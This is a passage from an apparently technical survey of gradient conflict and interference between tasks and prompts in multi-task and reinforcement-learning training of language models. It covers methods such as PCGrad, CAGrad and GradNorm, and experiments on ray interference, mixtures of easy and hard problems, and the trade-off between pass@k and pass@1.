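In the example, g₁ becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4), and g₂ becomes (−2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum, (0.2, 1.4), has a positive inner product with both original gradients, so the step helps both tasks. If two gradients don't conflict, PCGrad doesn't project them against each other.

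**CAGrad**, from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), keeps the update d near the average gradient g₀. Among all updates with |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|, it picks the one that maximizes the smallest gain, min ⟨gᵢ, d⟩. The constant c lies between 0 and 1. At c = 0 the update is the plain average, and for very large c its direction would be that of the minimum-norm method. In the example, c = 0.5 gives an update of about (−0.15, 0.5), which still harms task 1. The update helps both tasks only if c is above 0.71.

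**GradNorm.** Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, change the lengths of the gradients and leave their directions alone. Each task has an adjustable weight, and the algorithm repeats these steps during training:

1. Measure the length of each task's weighted gradient, usually on the last layer that the tasks share, and take the average length.
2. Divide each task's current loss by its initial loss, then by the mean of this ratio over tasks. A result above 1 means that the task is learning more slowly than the others.
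3. Set each task's target length to the average length times this result raised to a chosen exponent, so slow tasks get longer gradients.
4. Move the weights to bring the lengths closer to their targets, and rescale the weights so that they sum to the number of tasks.

With an exponent of 0, all the target lengths are the same, and the weights in the example would settle at 1.38 for task 1 and 0.62 for task 2. For two tasks, averaging gradients of equal length never harms either task to first order, whatever the angle between them. This is not guaranteed for three or more tasks.

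The table compares the updates, with PCGrad's sum halved to put it on the same scale as the average. Each update is a weighted combination of g₁ and g₂, and the second column gives task 1's share of the total weight.

| Method | Weight on task 1 | Update | Change in task 1 | Change in task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50% | (−0.50, 0.50) | −0.50 | +1.50 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 63% | (−0.15, 0.50) | −0.15 | +0.79 |
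| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | 68% | (0.07, 0.50) | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| PCGrad | 68% | (0.10, 0.70) | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| GradNorm, exponent 0 | 69% | (0.07, 0.31) | +0.07 | +0.16 |
| Minimum norm | 70% | (0.10, 0.30) | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Any share between 66.7% and 71.4% helps both tasks at this point, and a fixed weight in that range would do as well as an elaborate method. The elaborate methods differ from fixed weights only in recomputing the shares at every step. Protecting task 1 also reduces the total gain: PCGrad's update has the same length as the plain average, but it raises the sum of the two objectives by 0.6, while the plain average raises it by 1.0.

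A conflict between two tasks also differs from a conflict between a task and the final update. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) calls a set of gradients strongly non-conflicting if no pair has a negative inner product, and weakly non-conflicting if the combined update has no negative inner product with any task's gradient. In the example, the gradients fail the strong condition, but PCGrad's update meets the weak one. Only the weak condition determines whether a step makes some task worse. When there are many tasks, many pairs can conflict even though the plain average of the gradients harms no task.

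### Where the methods stop

Yu and colleagues prove a convergence result for PCGrad with two tasks. If both losses are convex and the step size is small enough for the curvature of their sum, PCGrad converges either to the optimum of the sum or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, with a cosine of −1. At such a point the projections remove both gradients entirely, so the update is zero, even if one gradient is much longer and following the summed gradient would still reduce the total loss. They expect noise in the gradient estimates to make exact opposition rare in practice. Their extension to more tasks also assumes that PCGrad's update stays within 60 degrees of the summed gradient.

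With a single parameter, any two conflicting gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the one-logit model with equal weights, a run that starts at z = 0.5 therefore stays there under PCGrad or the minimum-norm method, whereas averaging the gradients moves it to z = 0. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average objective when c is below 1, so it would also end at z = 0. With such c, CAGrad can take a different route from plain training, but it reaches the same endpoint if the average objective has only one stationary point.

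In the two-parameter model, which can reach both targets, PCGrad speeds up learning. When the prompts have equal weights, PCGrad's update points in the same direction as the plain one and is 1.98 times as long. The model needed 284 steps to move B's logit halfway to its target, and with PCGrad it would need about 143. Doubling the learning rate would have nearly the same effect.

Yu and colleagues write that "conflicting gradients are not detrimental on their own" and name two further conditions for harm, a large difference in the gradients' lengths and high curvature. When all three occur together, a step along the longer gradient improves its own task less, and damages the other task more, than the gradients predict. Yu and colleagues observed this combination early in training on two simulated robot tasks.

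"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" also gives sufficient conditions for one PCGrad step to reach a lower total loss than one plain gradient step. One condition is a step size of at least 2/(ℓ − ξL), where ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step, L is an upper bound on curvature everywhere, and ξ is a non-negative number that depends on the two gradients. Any such step size is at least 2/ℓ, and a plain step of that size does not lower the total loss. The theorem therefore compares PCGrad with a plain step that is too long, which a smaller learning rate could also fix.

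### Measuring negative transfer

In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) measure negative transfer as the average percentage drop from single-task performance. They trained a network on three street-scene tasks: labeling regions, separating individual objects and estimating disparity, which indicates distance. On average, performance was 10.6% below the single-task level with equal task weights and 1.4% above it with the best weights from 20 trials. Both averages combine gains and losses, since object separation improved under both sets of weights while region labeling got worse, by 19% with equal weights and 0.7% with the best ones.

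Chen and colleagues also found that joint training helped some tasks and harmed others on indoor scenes. Training them jointly with equal weights reduced the error in depth estimates from 1.038 to 0.944 meters, left the labeling error almost unchanged, and raised the error in estimating surface orientation from 0.169 to 0.192. GradNorm reduced the orientation error to 0.174, still slightly above the single-task result.

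Yang and colleagues also recorded gradient statistics for 19 sets of loss weights. Good sets tended to have task gradients of similar length, while the cosine between tasks did not distinguish good sets from bad ones. This is expected because multiplying a loss by a weight does not change its gradient's direction. The result is still strong evidence about what explains performance losses, since final performance varied widely while the measured conflict stayed about the same. However, the evidence is correlational, and similar lengths do not guarantee good performance. GradNorm, which balances lengths directly, lost 12.1% on the street scenes, slightly more than equal weights did.

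Negative transfer can also occur when the gradients are close to perpendicular. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained one network to predict several properties, including hardness and electrical resistivity. The mean cosine between the gradients of those two tasks was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028, yet joint training made the hardness predictions worse. The model explained 87% of the variation in hardness with 5,000 resistivity samples, but only 76% with 25,000. The imbalance in data between the tasks therefore seems a more likely cause than such a slight gradient conflict.

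### Task similarity and network capacity

Related tasks can help each other by requiring the same internal features. Liu and colleagues mention an early network that recognized doors better when it also learned to recognize doorknobs. *CRLoMTL* (2026) attributes negative transfer to imbalance between tasks, differences in difficulty or amount of data, and conflicting gradients. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) adds insufficient shared capacity as a cause.

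*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) analyzes the role of capacity exactly for a linear network with one shared layer of width q and a separate output for each of k tasks. If no task's best predictions are a combination of the others', the network can reach every task's optimum at once when q is at least k. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any positive task weights lead to it. When q is less than k, the shared layer is too narrow and at least one task must fall short of its optimum. Nonlinear networks that are wide enough also have a single-point front, but the theory does not give the width a language model would need for a given set of prompts.

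In experiments, larger networks have reduced competition between tasks. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models from English into French and Chinese. Going from 120 million to 187 million parameters improved the whole trade-off curve between the two languages. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that a simple multi-task network outperformed more specialized designs when enlarged to the same number of parameters. Most of the benefit came from enlarging the critic, the network that estimates future reward. GRPO has no critic, so this gain may not carry over to it.

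No network, however large, can satisfy two tasks that require incompatible outputs for the same input, such as two scoring rules that reward opposite answers to the same prompt.

### The case for plain weighted sums

Two comparisons in 2022 cast doubt on whether editing gradients helps. In one of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues added up the task losses and used standard techniques from single-task training, such as penalties on large weights. None of the specialized methods consistently did better than this.

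The comparison included reinforcement learning on Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad learned all tasks in a set of ten and about 70% in a set of fifty, while ordinary training of a single policy learned fewer than half the tasks in each set. Kurin and colleagues modified ordinary training by storing more past experience, penalizing the policy network's weights and normalizing rewards differently. PCGrad's advantage then disappeared on the ten tasks and was no longer significant on the fifty. Ordinary training on the fifty tasks took about 15 hours, while PCGrad took more than a week. On a 40-task image benchmark, PCGrad was roughly 35 times slower.

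Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods helped by limiting overfitting. PCGrad and the minimum-norm method have more stopping points than plain training, so they may stop before the network fits its training data too closely. On the 40-task benchmark, plain training without extra penalties quickly brought every task's training loss close to its optimum, so conflicting gradients did not limit performance there. The overfitting explanation is harder to apply to a language model whose average reward on its training prompts is still low.

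Xin and colleagues compared the specialized methods with a full range of fixed weights. For translation from English to French and Chinese, the results of every specialized method fell on the trade-off curve produced by the fixed weights. In most runs, the weights these methods computed hardly changed during training. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, fixed weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gave better test results on both languages than any specialized method.

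They also found that results varied six to seven times as much across just three widely spaced learning rates as across random seeds. A new method can therefore look better merely because its developers tuned it more thoroughly than the baseline.

The objection rests on a theorem that if all the losses are convex, some set of fixed loss weights reaches each point on the Pareto front, so no method can beat training to convergence with well-chosen weights. Hu and colleagues reply that neural networks do not meet this condition. In their linear network with too little width, weighted sums generally miss some Pareto-optimal points, especially those that balance the tasks. They tested this by training a network with a shared layer of width one to predict three torques in a robot arm. The solutions from 100,000 random sets of loss weights clustered where the network did well on only one or two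 of the torques, whereas the minimum-norm method found balanced solutions.

Hu and colleagues also show that choosing at random between two networks removes the problem, because the mixture's losses are averages of the two networks' losses. This result is relevant to language models because their outputs are already random. For a single prompt, the expected reward minus a KL penalty is a concave function of the policy, so fixed weights would reach every Pareto-optimal compromise if the family of policies were convex. Neural networks generally don't meet that condition, so in theory fixed weights can still miss some compromises, but nobody has shown how large this gap is for reinforcement learning on prompts.

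A more practical reply is that finding good weights can take many training runs. The best set in the comparison by Yang and colleagues took 20, whereas large language models are often trained only once. Their method adjusts the weights early in a run, mainly to balance gradient lengths or losses, and then fixes them. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the share of each data source throughout pretraining, using the length and noise of its gradient. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on two languages, they report a 7.1% improvement in average accuracy over the baselines.

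Li and colleagues found little gradient conflict in pretraining. In a one-billion-parameter model trained on six languages, the cosine similarity between the gradients of different languages seldom fell below −0.1. In a 750-million-parameter model trained on six kinds of English text, it was mostly positive, and PCGrad performed about as well as plain mixing. These cosines may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because pretraining predicts text from a fixed dataset, while in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own responses and some of them have negative advantages.

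The 2025 results suggest that choosing weights well works better than editing gradient directions, but they do not settle the question for reinforcement learning. Research on gradient conflict has continued; *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), for example, applies MGDA, CAGrad and PCGrad to language model fine-tuning.

### When every prompt is a task

A mathematics training set may contain 20,000 prompts, each with its own objective. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing a gradient for each prompt would take 384 gigabytes for a batch of 128 and 60 terabytes for the whole set. Training only a low-rank adapter with 2.6 million parameters reduces the storage for the batch to about 0.7 gigabytes, which makes gradient surgery feasible. Computing the 128 gradients still requires separate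 backward passes or special code, and gradient surgery has to compare 8,128 pairs.

Some shortcuts from multi-task learning fail when the tasks are different prompts. Sener and Koltun avoid separate backward passes by comparing the tasks' gradients with respect to the network's internal representation of the inputs. Their tasks share the same images, but two prompts are different inputs. Each prompt's reward depends only on its own representation, so the gradients do not overlap and their inner product is always zero. No two prompts would appear to conflict under this method.

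Liu and colleagues offer a version of CAGrad that needs less computation and does transfer to prompts. It computes separate gradients for a small sample of tasks and treats the average gradient of the rest as one more task. In a batch of 128 prompts, it might protect eight individually and the other 120 only as a group.

Prompts whose GRPO groups have identical rewards cause a different difficulty, because their reward gradients are zero. The minimum-norm method can put all its weight on such a prompt and get an update of length zero. Without a KL penalty, one such prompt would halt learning on the entire batch. GradNorm would run into trouble as well, since no finite weight gives a zero gradient a positive length. The small policy gradients at low success rates also create an imbalance between prompts, even if all rewards have the same scale. (Ray interference, in which tasks already being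 solved take up learning and stall the others, is a related effect.)

Noise makes conflict hard to detect from a few responses. Suppose the random part of each gradient estimate is three times as long as the true gradient and independent between prompts. The expected squared length of an estimate is then ten times that of the true gradient, so a true cosine of −0.5 would appear as about −0.05. If the true gradients are perpendicular, about half of the estimated pairs will seem to conflict, and PCGrad will change only those. In a plain average, the errors cancel over many batches, but their effect on PCGrad's updates may not, because PCGrad treats positive and negative inner products differently.

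GradNorm is also hard to apply to individual prompts because it compares each task's current loss with its initial loss, and a run may sample a given prompt only a few times. Xin and colleagues searched over the balance between two languages, but a similar search over 20,000 separate weights isn't feasible.

Even an accurate gradient cosine is harder to interpret for prompts than for tasks that share their inputs. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) used a dataset in which every task had labels for the same chemical compounds. Gradient cosines had a correlation of 0.94 with an empirical measure of how related the tasks were, but this correlation weakened steadily as the tasks shared fewer compounds. Different prompts are always separate inputs, so a low cosine between two mathematics problems may reflect their wording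 as much as the skills they require.

Grouping prompts into domains again gives a small number of tasks, with gradients that are less noisy and practical to store. However, a domain's gradient is an average over its prompts. The gradients of two domains can have a positive cosine similarity while the prompt gradients within each domain cancel one another, and a method that compares only domain gradients cannot detect this.

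## Experiments with a few prompts

With only a few prompts, researchers can train a model on one prompt alone, repeat the run with a second prompt added, and compare the success rates. The difference measures interference directly, without storing or comparing gradients.

### Ray interference

A policy rarely generates a correct response to a prompt with a low success rate, so the reward gradient is small and learning speed depends on current success. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied what happens when gradient conflict is added to this dependence. (The name comes from a plot of the learning dynamics that looks like a ray fish.)

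Their smallest model chooses between two answers on each of two prompts, and the right answer differs between the prompts. It has one parameter for each prompt and a third, shared parameter that favors the same answer on both. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates, the prompt gradients are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1)

∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1).

Their cosine is −0.5 at every parameter setting. When the model follows the sum of the two gradients, J₁ changes at the rate

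2 J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂).

The first term is the effect of the prompt's own gradient, and the second is interference from the other prompt. J₁ falls whenever J₁(1 − J₁) is less than half of J₂(1 − J₂). Schaul and colleagues call the dynamics winner-take-all when the summed gradient improves performance on only one prompt.

Suppose the success rates start at 5% and 30%. The first rate drops to about 1% while the second climbs above 97%. By then the second prompt's gradient has almost vanished, and the first rate begins to recover. That rate takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as it would if the model trained on the first prompt alone. In between, the total reward hardly changes, so the learning curve plateaus. When the two success rates add up to one, the total reward rises at a rate of 2J₁²(1 − J₁)², which is 0.125 when both rates are 50% and about 0.0002 when they are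 1% and 99%.

Gradient conflict alone does not produce these plateaus. In supervised training on the correct answers, the factor J(1 − J) becomes 1 − J, which is largest for the prompt with the lowest success rate. The cosine between the gradients is still −0.5, but success rates that start at 5% and 30% now both rise. In simulations, about 20% of the reinforcement learning runs crossed a very flat plateau. Such plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues used supervised training, generated the training answers at random, or gave each prompt its own network. With eight prompts, networks typically learned about three first and then the rest one at a time, with exponentially longer plateaus each time.

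GRPO weakens the link between success rate and learning speed but does not remove it. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation replaces the factor J(1 − J), where J is the success rate, with its square root, which is still zero when J is zero. With small groups and a very low success rate, almost every group contains only wrong answers, so the expected update is again proportional to J.

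Schaul and colleagues caution that plateaus are not universal in deep reinforcement learning, even in complex tasks. This may be because positive interference outweighs negative interference, or because common training techniques already reduce the problem.

### One hard problem with an easy partner

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) looked for ray interference in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They used GRPO without a KL penalty to train it on a hard mathematics problem in three ways: alone, with a related easy problem, and with an unrelated easy problem. They measured relatedness by comparing text embeddings. The base model had similar success rates on the two easy problems.

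When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it usually got no reward until it happened to produce a correct response, and after that it learned quickly. Adding the easy, unrelated problem greatly slowed its progress on the hard one. The model soon solved the easy problem, while its success on the hard problem stagnated.

The effect of the related problem is less clear. Qu and colleagues write in their main text that it slightly speeds up training, but in a figure caption they write that it only partly relieves the interference and that the hard problem still takes many more steps than when trained alone. In both accounts, the related problem was a better partner than the unrelated one. Comparing the two partners is also fairer than comparing either with training alone, because each partner takes up part of the training batch, while the hard problem alone gets the whole batch.

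The size of the slowdown may not generalize, because the experiment used one hard problem and the time of the first correct response depends on luck. The experiment also can't show whether gradient conflict caused the slowdown, because until the model produces a correct response to the hard problem, every update comes from the easy one and affects the hard one only through spillover.

### Mixtures of easy and hard problems

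Qu and colleagues then trained on 256 hard problems, alone or mixed with 256 easy ones. The base model had failed all 128 attempts at each hard problem, while the easy problems had success rates of about 30%. Adding the easy problems sped up early progress on the hard set, but progress then levelled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. When the easy problems were replaced with ones that had success rates of about 60%, the model solved even fewer hard problems.

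Their remedy, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), gives the model the opening part of a human-written solution to each hard problem. They use the shortest opening from which the base model can reach the right answer at least once. The model then trains on the problem both with and without this opening. It gets a reward for completing the solution correctly, but it never trains to reproduce the opening.

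The table gives success rates in percent. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition that was not part of the training set.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| Hard, with openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with openings | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 |
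| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with openings | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 |

Adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%, and adding versions of the hard problems with openings brought it back to 14.0%. Some of the loss may be due to dilution, since the hard problems then make up only about a fifth of the training prompts. The recovery doesn't show how much, because the versions with openings also give the model extra practice on the same hard problems.

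Going from 256 to 1,000 easy problems lowered pass@1 on the hard set by almost three quarters but left pass@16 slightly higher. The model therefore became less reliable on the hard set, but the number of problems it could solve did not clearly fall. Joint training made the model learn less on the hard set, though average pass@1 stayed above the base model's 0.6% with every mixture. Adding easy problems helped considerably on AIME 2025, whose difficulty is closer to that of the easy problems.

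Two other remedies failed. Rewarding randomness in the model's choice of tokens made its output increasingly random without increasing the number of hard problems it could solve. Optimizing pass@k did not help either, because multiplying a gradient of zero by even a large number still gives zero.

The gain from the openings depends on positive interference between two versions of the same problem, one with the opening and one without. Qu and colleagues tested this by instructing the model to continue from the opening without restating or referring to it. The model became more successful with the opening, but less successful without it than under the normal instructions. They conclude that the model learns more about the original problem when it revisits the early steps.

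### Training on one problem after another

Training on problems in sequence can show how each one affects performance on those already learned. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three mathematics problems, one at a time. Before each stage, they chose a problem that the current model solved only some of the time. They used GRPO with low-rank adapters and no KL penalty, and regularly tested the models on all three problems, with 16 responses to each.

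In the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, problem 3 was to find the volume of a prism, problem 2 was a variant of the same question, and problem 1 came from a different family. The table shows the number of correct responses out of 16.

| Point in training | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| After 500 steps on problem 1 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| After 500 steps on problem 2 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
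| After 650 steps on problem 3 | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| After 200 more steps on problem 1 | 16 | 5 | 9 |

Training on problem 2 helped the related problem 3 and harmed problem 1. A single measurement with 16 responses is noisy, but the pattern held at all 14 checkpoints from step 50 to step 700. Across these checkpoints, problem 1 scored at most 12, down from 16 at the start, and problem 3 scored at least 7, up from 2.

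Returning to training on problem 1 did more damage. Correct responses on four variants of the prism question fell from 64 out of 64 to 23, and average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 80.2% to 78.5%. Cui and colleagues call this reverse interference. However, the prism score had already fallen to 22 after 25 steps, when the score on problem 1 was still 10 out of 16. Most of the loss came before any gain on problem 1, so it is hard to explain as the two problems competing for limited capacity. The perfect score may simply have been fragile. Restarting training on some other problem, or on the prism question itself, would help test this.

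The retraining run generated 3,200 responses. In a separate comparison, Cui and colleagues trained models on three problems in sequence or on a whole pool of 28 to 69 problems jointly, using 33,600 responses for each method. Sequential training had the higher benchmark average for the smallest and largest models, and joint training did for the middle one. Because the two methods used different numbers of problems, the comparison can't isolate the effect of interference.

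The smaller models behaved differently. In the 2-billion-parameter model, success on problem 1 reached 16 out of 16 and stayed there through both later stages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 300 steps of training on problem 1 reduced success on that problem from 5 to 1. Later training on problem 2 reduced success on that problem from 10 to 0 within 200 steps. Each batch contained only one prompt, so interference between prompts in a batch cannot explain these losses. Sampling noise, overly large steps or some other optimization failure must have caused them, and could also contribute to losses in runs with many prompts.

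### When one problem improves many others

Other experiments with a single problem found large positive interference. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, filled every batch of 128 with copies of the same problem. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, specializes in mathematics. Training it on one question about wind pressure on a sail raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 74.0% at the best checkpoint. Training it on 1,209 problems that included this question raised its accuracy to 75.2%.

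Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 different problems. Training on twelve of them improved accuracy in all seven MATH500 subjects. For example, training on one geometry problem raised number theory accuracy from 24.2% to 83.9%. The two exceptions were a problem whose answer was labeled incorrectly and one that was too difficult, so the model almost never received a reward on either.

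Much of this improvement came from learning to present answers properly. The base model put its answer in the required box on only 60% of the MATH500 problems. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong, training on the sail problem still raised accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded correct answers. The format reward therefore produced about four fifths of the gain. Because presenting answers properly helps on nearly every problem, whatever its subject, the remaining 7 points are better evidence that practice on one problem improves reasoning on others.

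Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, extended the experiment to other sciences with a general model of 7 billion parameters. Training on one prealgebra problem raised average accuracy over eight subject groups from 6.4% to 29.2%, compared with 25.0% for training on 1,389 selected mathematics problems. But putting a prealgebra example in the untrained model's prompt already raised accuracy to 19.4%, which suggests that much of the gain drew on ability the model already had. The effect also depended on the problem chosen, and training on one geometry problem raised biology accuracy from 5.1% to 55.1% while mathematics fell from 20.4% to 15.5%.

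Models that already followed instructions well gained much less. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the sail problem raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks by 17.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but by only 1.5 points for its instruction-tuned version. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different model family, also gained 1.5 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly reports that on mathematics, Llama models soon stop improving when they have few training problems, while Qwen models do about as well with any number.

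These results are compatible with the harm that Qu and colleagues and Cui and colleagues found. Early in training, many prompts may require the same change, such as finishing with a readable answer, so an update on one helps the rest. Both studies started from instruction-tuned models, which had fewer of these shared improvements left to make. The balance between help and harm can also differ between test sets. In the study by Wang and colleagues, training on the set of 1,209 mathematics problems lowered accuracy on easy science questions from 48.0% to 42.2%, while training on the sail problem alone raised it to 52.0%.

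### Coupled problems with self-generated rewards

A shared change can also be harmful to every problem. In label-free reinforcement learning, no answer key is available, so the algorithm samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that agree with the majority. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models N such problems, each with two possible answers. Problem i has the log-odds

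zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. If p is the probability of the first answer and the algorithm samples three answers, the average update has the size

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

It is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below, so it always favors the answer that the model already prefers. With a learning rate of η, the log-odds then change at the rate

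(η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems).

The first term, self-coupling, makes the model more certain of its current answer to each problem. It is divided by N because training visits each problem less often when there are more of them. The second term, shared coupling, moves the model towards giving the same answer to every problem. It does not shrink as N grows, because every problem updates the shared parameter.

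If half the problems favor each answer, the average of F is zero and the shared term vanishes. Random sampling soon upsets this balance slightly. The imbalance grows as long as the model gives its preferred answers less than about 79% of the time, and shrinks once it is more certain than that. The outcome depends on whether the individual problems become certain before the imbalance takes over. More problems make each one slower to become certain, and this gives a critical number of problems,

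N_c ≈ Λ / ( λ² log[ F∗/F(a) ] ),

where a is the initial size of the log-odds, F∗ ≈ 0.096 is the largest value of F, and Λ is about 2.6 in Ding's simulations. With λ = 0.1 and preferred answers that start at a probability of 62%, the formula gives roughly 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536. Above it, the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Its self-assigned reward approached 1 while its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

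The kernel version of the model extends this to neural networks, using a table (the kernel) of inner products between the gradients of different problems' log-odds. It also shows a protective coupling, in which becoming more certain about one problem makes the network more certain of its existing answers to the others. If this coupling is strong enough, adding problems does not cause collapse.

Ding tested the role of the shared coupling in a small Transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits summed to more than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves of the input reversed the sign of the output. This removed the shared direction, and the network never collapsed. Adding a shared bias back made it collapse again. This is strong evidence that the coupling caused the collapse, because the experiment changed the coupling itself.

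Kernel measurements taken before training predicted collapse less well. Simulations based on them were right in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. One network with almost no risk by this measure collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, but cites an earlier study in which label-free training of language models was stable with up to 128 problems and consistently failed with 512 or more.

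With a correct answer key, the update in the same model has size p(1 − p), where p is now the success rate, and always favors the right answer. If all the problems start with the same success rate, an imbalance in the shared parameter grows only while that rate is below one half. Each problem's own parameter still moves towards the right answer, so the result is ray interference with many prompts, in which the imbalance delays learning but does not make wrong answers permanent.

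### From a pair of prompts to a batch

The experiments by Qu and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues show that training on one problem can harm performance on another, and that related problems tend to harm each other less or even help. It is hard to infer from them how much interference occurs in a large, varied batch, because the researchers chose only a few problems and each made up a large share of the training.

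There is also a mathematical limit on how far strong conflict between two prompts can extend to a batch. If B prompt gradients all have length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is c, the squared length of their sum is

B + B(B − 1)c.

The squared length of the batch gradient cannot be negative, so the average cosine c must be at least −1/(B − 1). Two prompts can have a cosine of −1, but in a batch of 128 the average can't be below about −0.008, where the gradients cancel completely. If c is only 0.01, the other 127 prompts together contribute about 1.3 times as much to a typical prompt's improvement as its own gradient does.

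Real gradients also differ in length, so an update dominated by a few prompts with long gradients can reduce performance on a hard prompt with a short one, even if the average cosine is positive. Nguyen and colleagues argue that winner-take-all learning occurs in training on about 40,000 mathematics problems, where the problems that the base model already often solves improve at the expense of the rest. Testing that claim requires measurements over many prompts.

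## Measurements across many mathematics problems

A set of 500 prompts contains 124,750 pairs, and measuring the inner product of every pair is expensive and noisy. Barakat and colleagues instead compare each prompt's gradient with the average gradient over all prompts. If p(x) is the success rate on prompt x and J₁ is average pass@1, the agreement score of the prompt is

a(x) = ⟨ ∇p(x), ∇J₁ ⟩.

When a prompt has a negative score, a small step that raises its success rate lowers average pass@1. The mean of a(x) over prompts equals |∇J₁|², which is never negative, so the positive scores at least offset the negative ones if all prompts have equal weight. An objective that gives more weight to the prompts with negative scores can make the weighted mean negative.

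### Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

Some researchers who trained models to maximize pass@k found that pass@1 fell. Barakat and colleagues cite code-generation runs by Walder and Karkhanis as an example. The fall is puzzling because, on any single prompt, the pass@k gradient is just the pass@1 gradient times the weight w(x) = k(1 − p(x))ᵏ⁻¹, which is never negative. Any disagreement must therefore come from averaging over prompts. The average pass@k gradient is ∇J_k = E[ w(x) ∇p(x) ], and its inner product with the pass@1 gradient is

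⟨ ∇J_k, ∇J₁ ⟩ = E[ w(x) a(x) ].

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. Since the average of a(x) is |∇J₁|², this gives

⟨ ∇J_k, ∇J₁ ⟩ = E[w] |∇J₁|² + Cov( w, a ).

The first term cannot be negative, so the two gradients oppose each other only if the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than the first term. This happens when prompts with low success rates tend to have low agreement scores. Some scores must be below zero, so some pairs of prompts must have conflicting gradients.

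The two-parameter model from the beginning, which mostly solves prompt A and mostly fails prompt B, meets this condition for pass@10.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Agreement score | +0.0021 | −0.0013 |
| Pass@10 weight | 0.00000023 | 3.9 |
| Success rate after one pass@10 step | 0.72 | 0.21 |

The first term of the identity is 0.0007 and the covariance is −0.0033, so the inner product of the pass@1 and pass@10 gradients is −0.0026. Their cosine is −0.77. A step of size 5 along the pass@10 gradient raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

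The identity holds for any set of weights, so it also applies to GRPO. With large groups, GRPO weights each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2.9 for A and 3.3 for B. The inner product is then +0.0007, so a small GRPO step raises average pass@1 even though the cosine between the two prompts' gradients is still −0.98.

A larger k makes opposition more likely, because the ratio between the weights of a hard prompt and an easy one grows exponentially with k. Barakat and colleagues derive a threshold for a simplified case. Suppose that a fraction q of the prompts have agreement scores of −m or lower and success rates of at most ε, while all other prompts have success rates of at least δ, which is larger than ε. Let G² be an upper bound on the size of any agreement score. The pass@k and pass@1 gradients then oppose each other whenever

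k > 1 + log[ (1 − q)G² / (qm) ] / log[ (1 − ε)/(1 − δ) ].

For example, let q be 10%, G² be ten times m, and ε be 0.1. If all the other prompts have success rates of at least 0.5, the formula guarantees opposition from k = 9. If that minimum is 0.2, the guarantee starts at k = 40. Opposition may begin earlier, since the formula assumes the worst case for every prompt. In the two-prompt example, it begins at k = 2. The formula also requires every prompt with a strongly negative score to be harder than every other prompt, and Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts may not divide this way.

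### Gradients in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters

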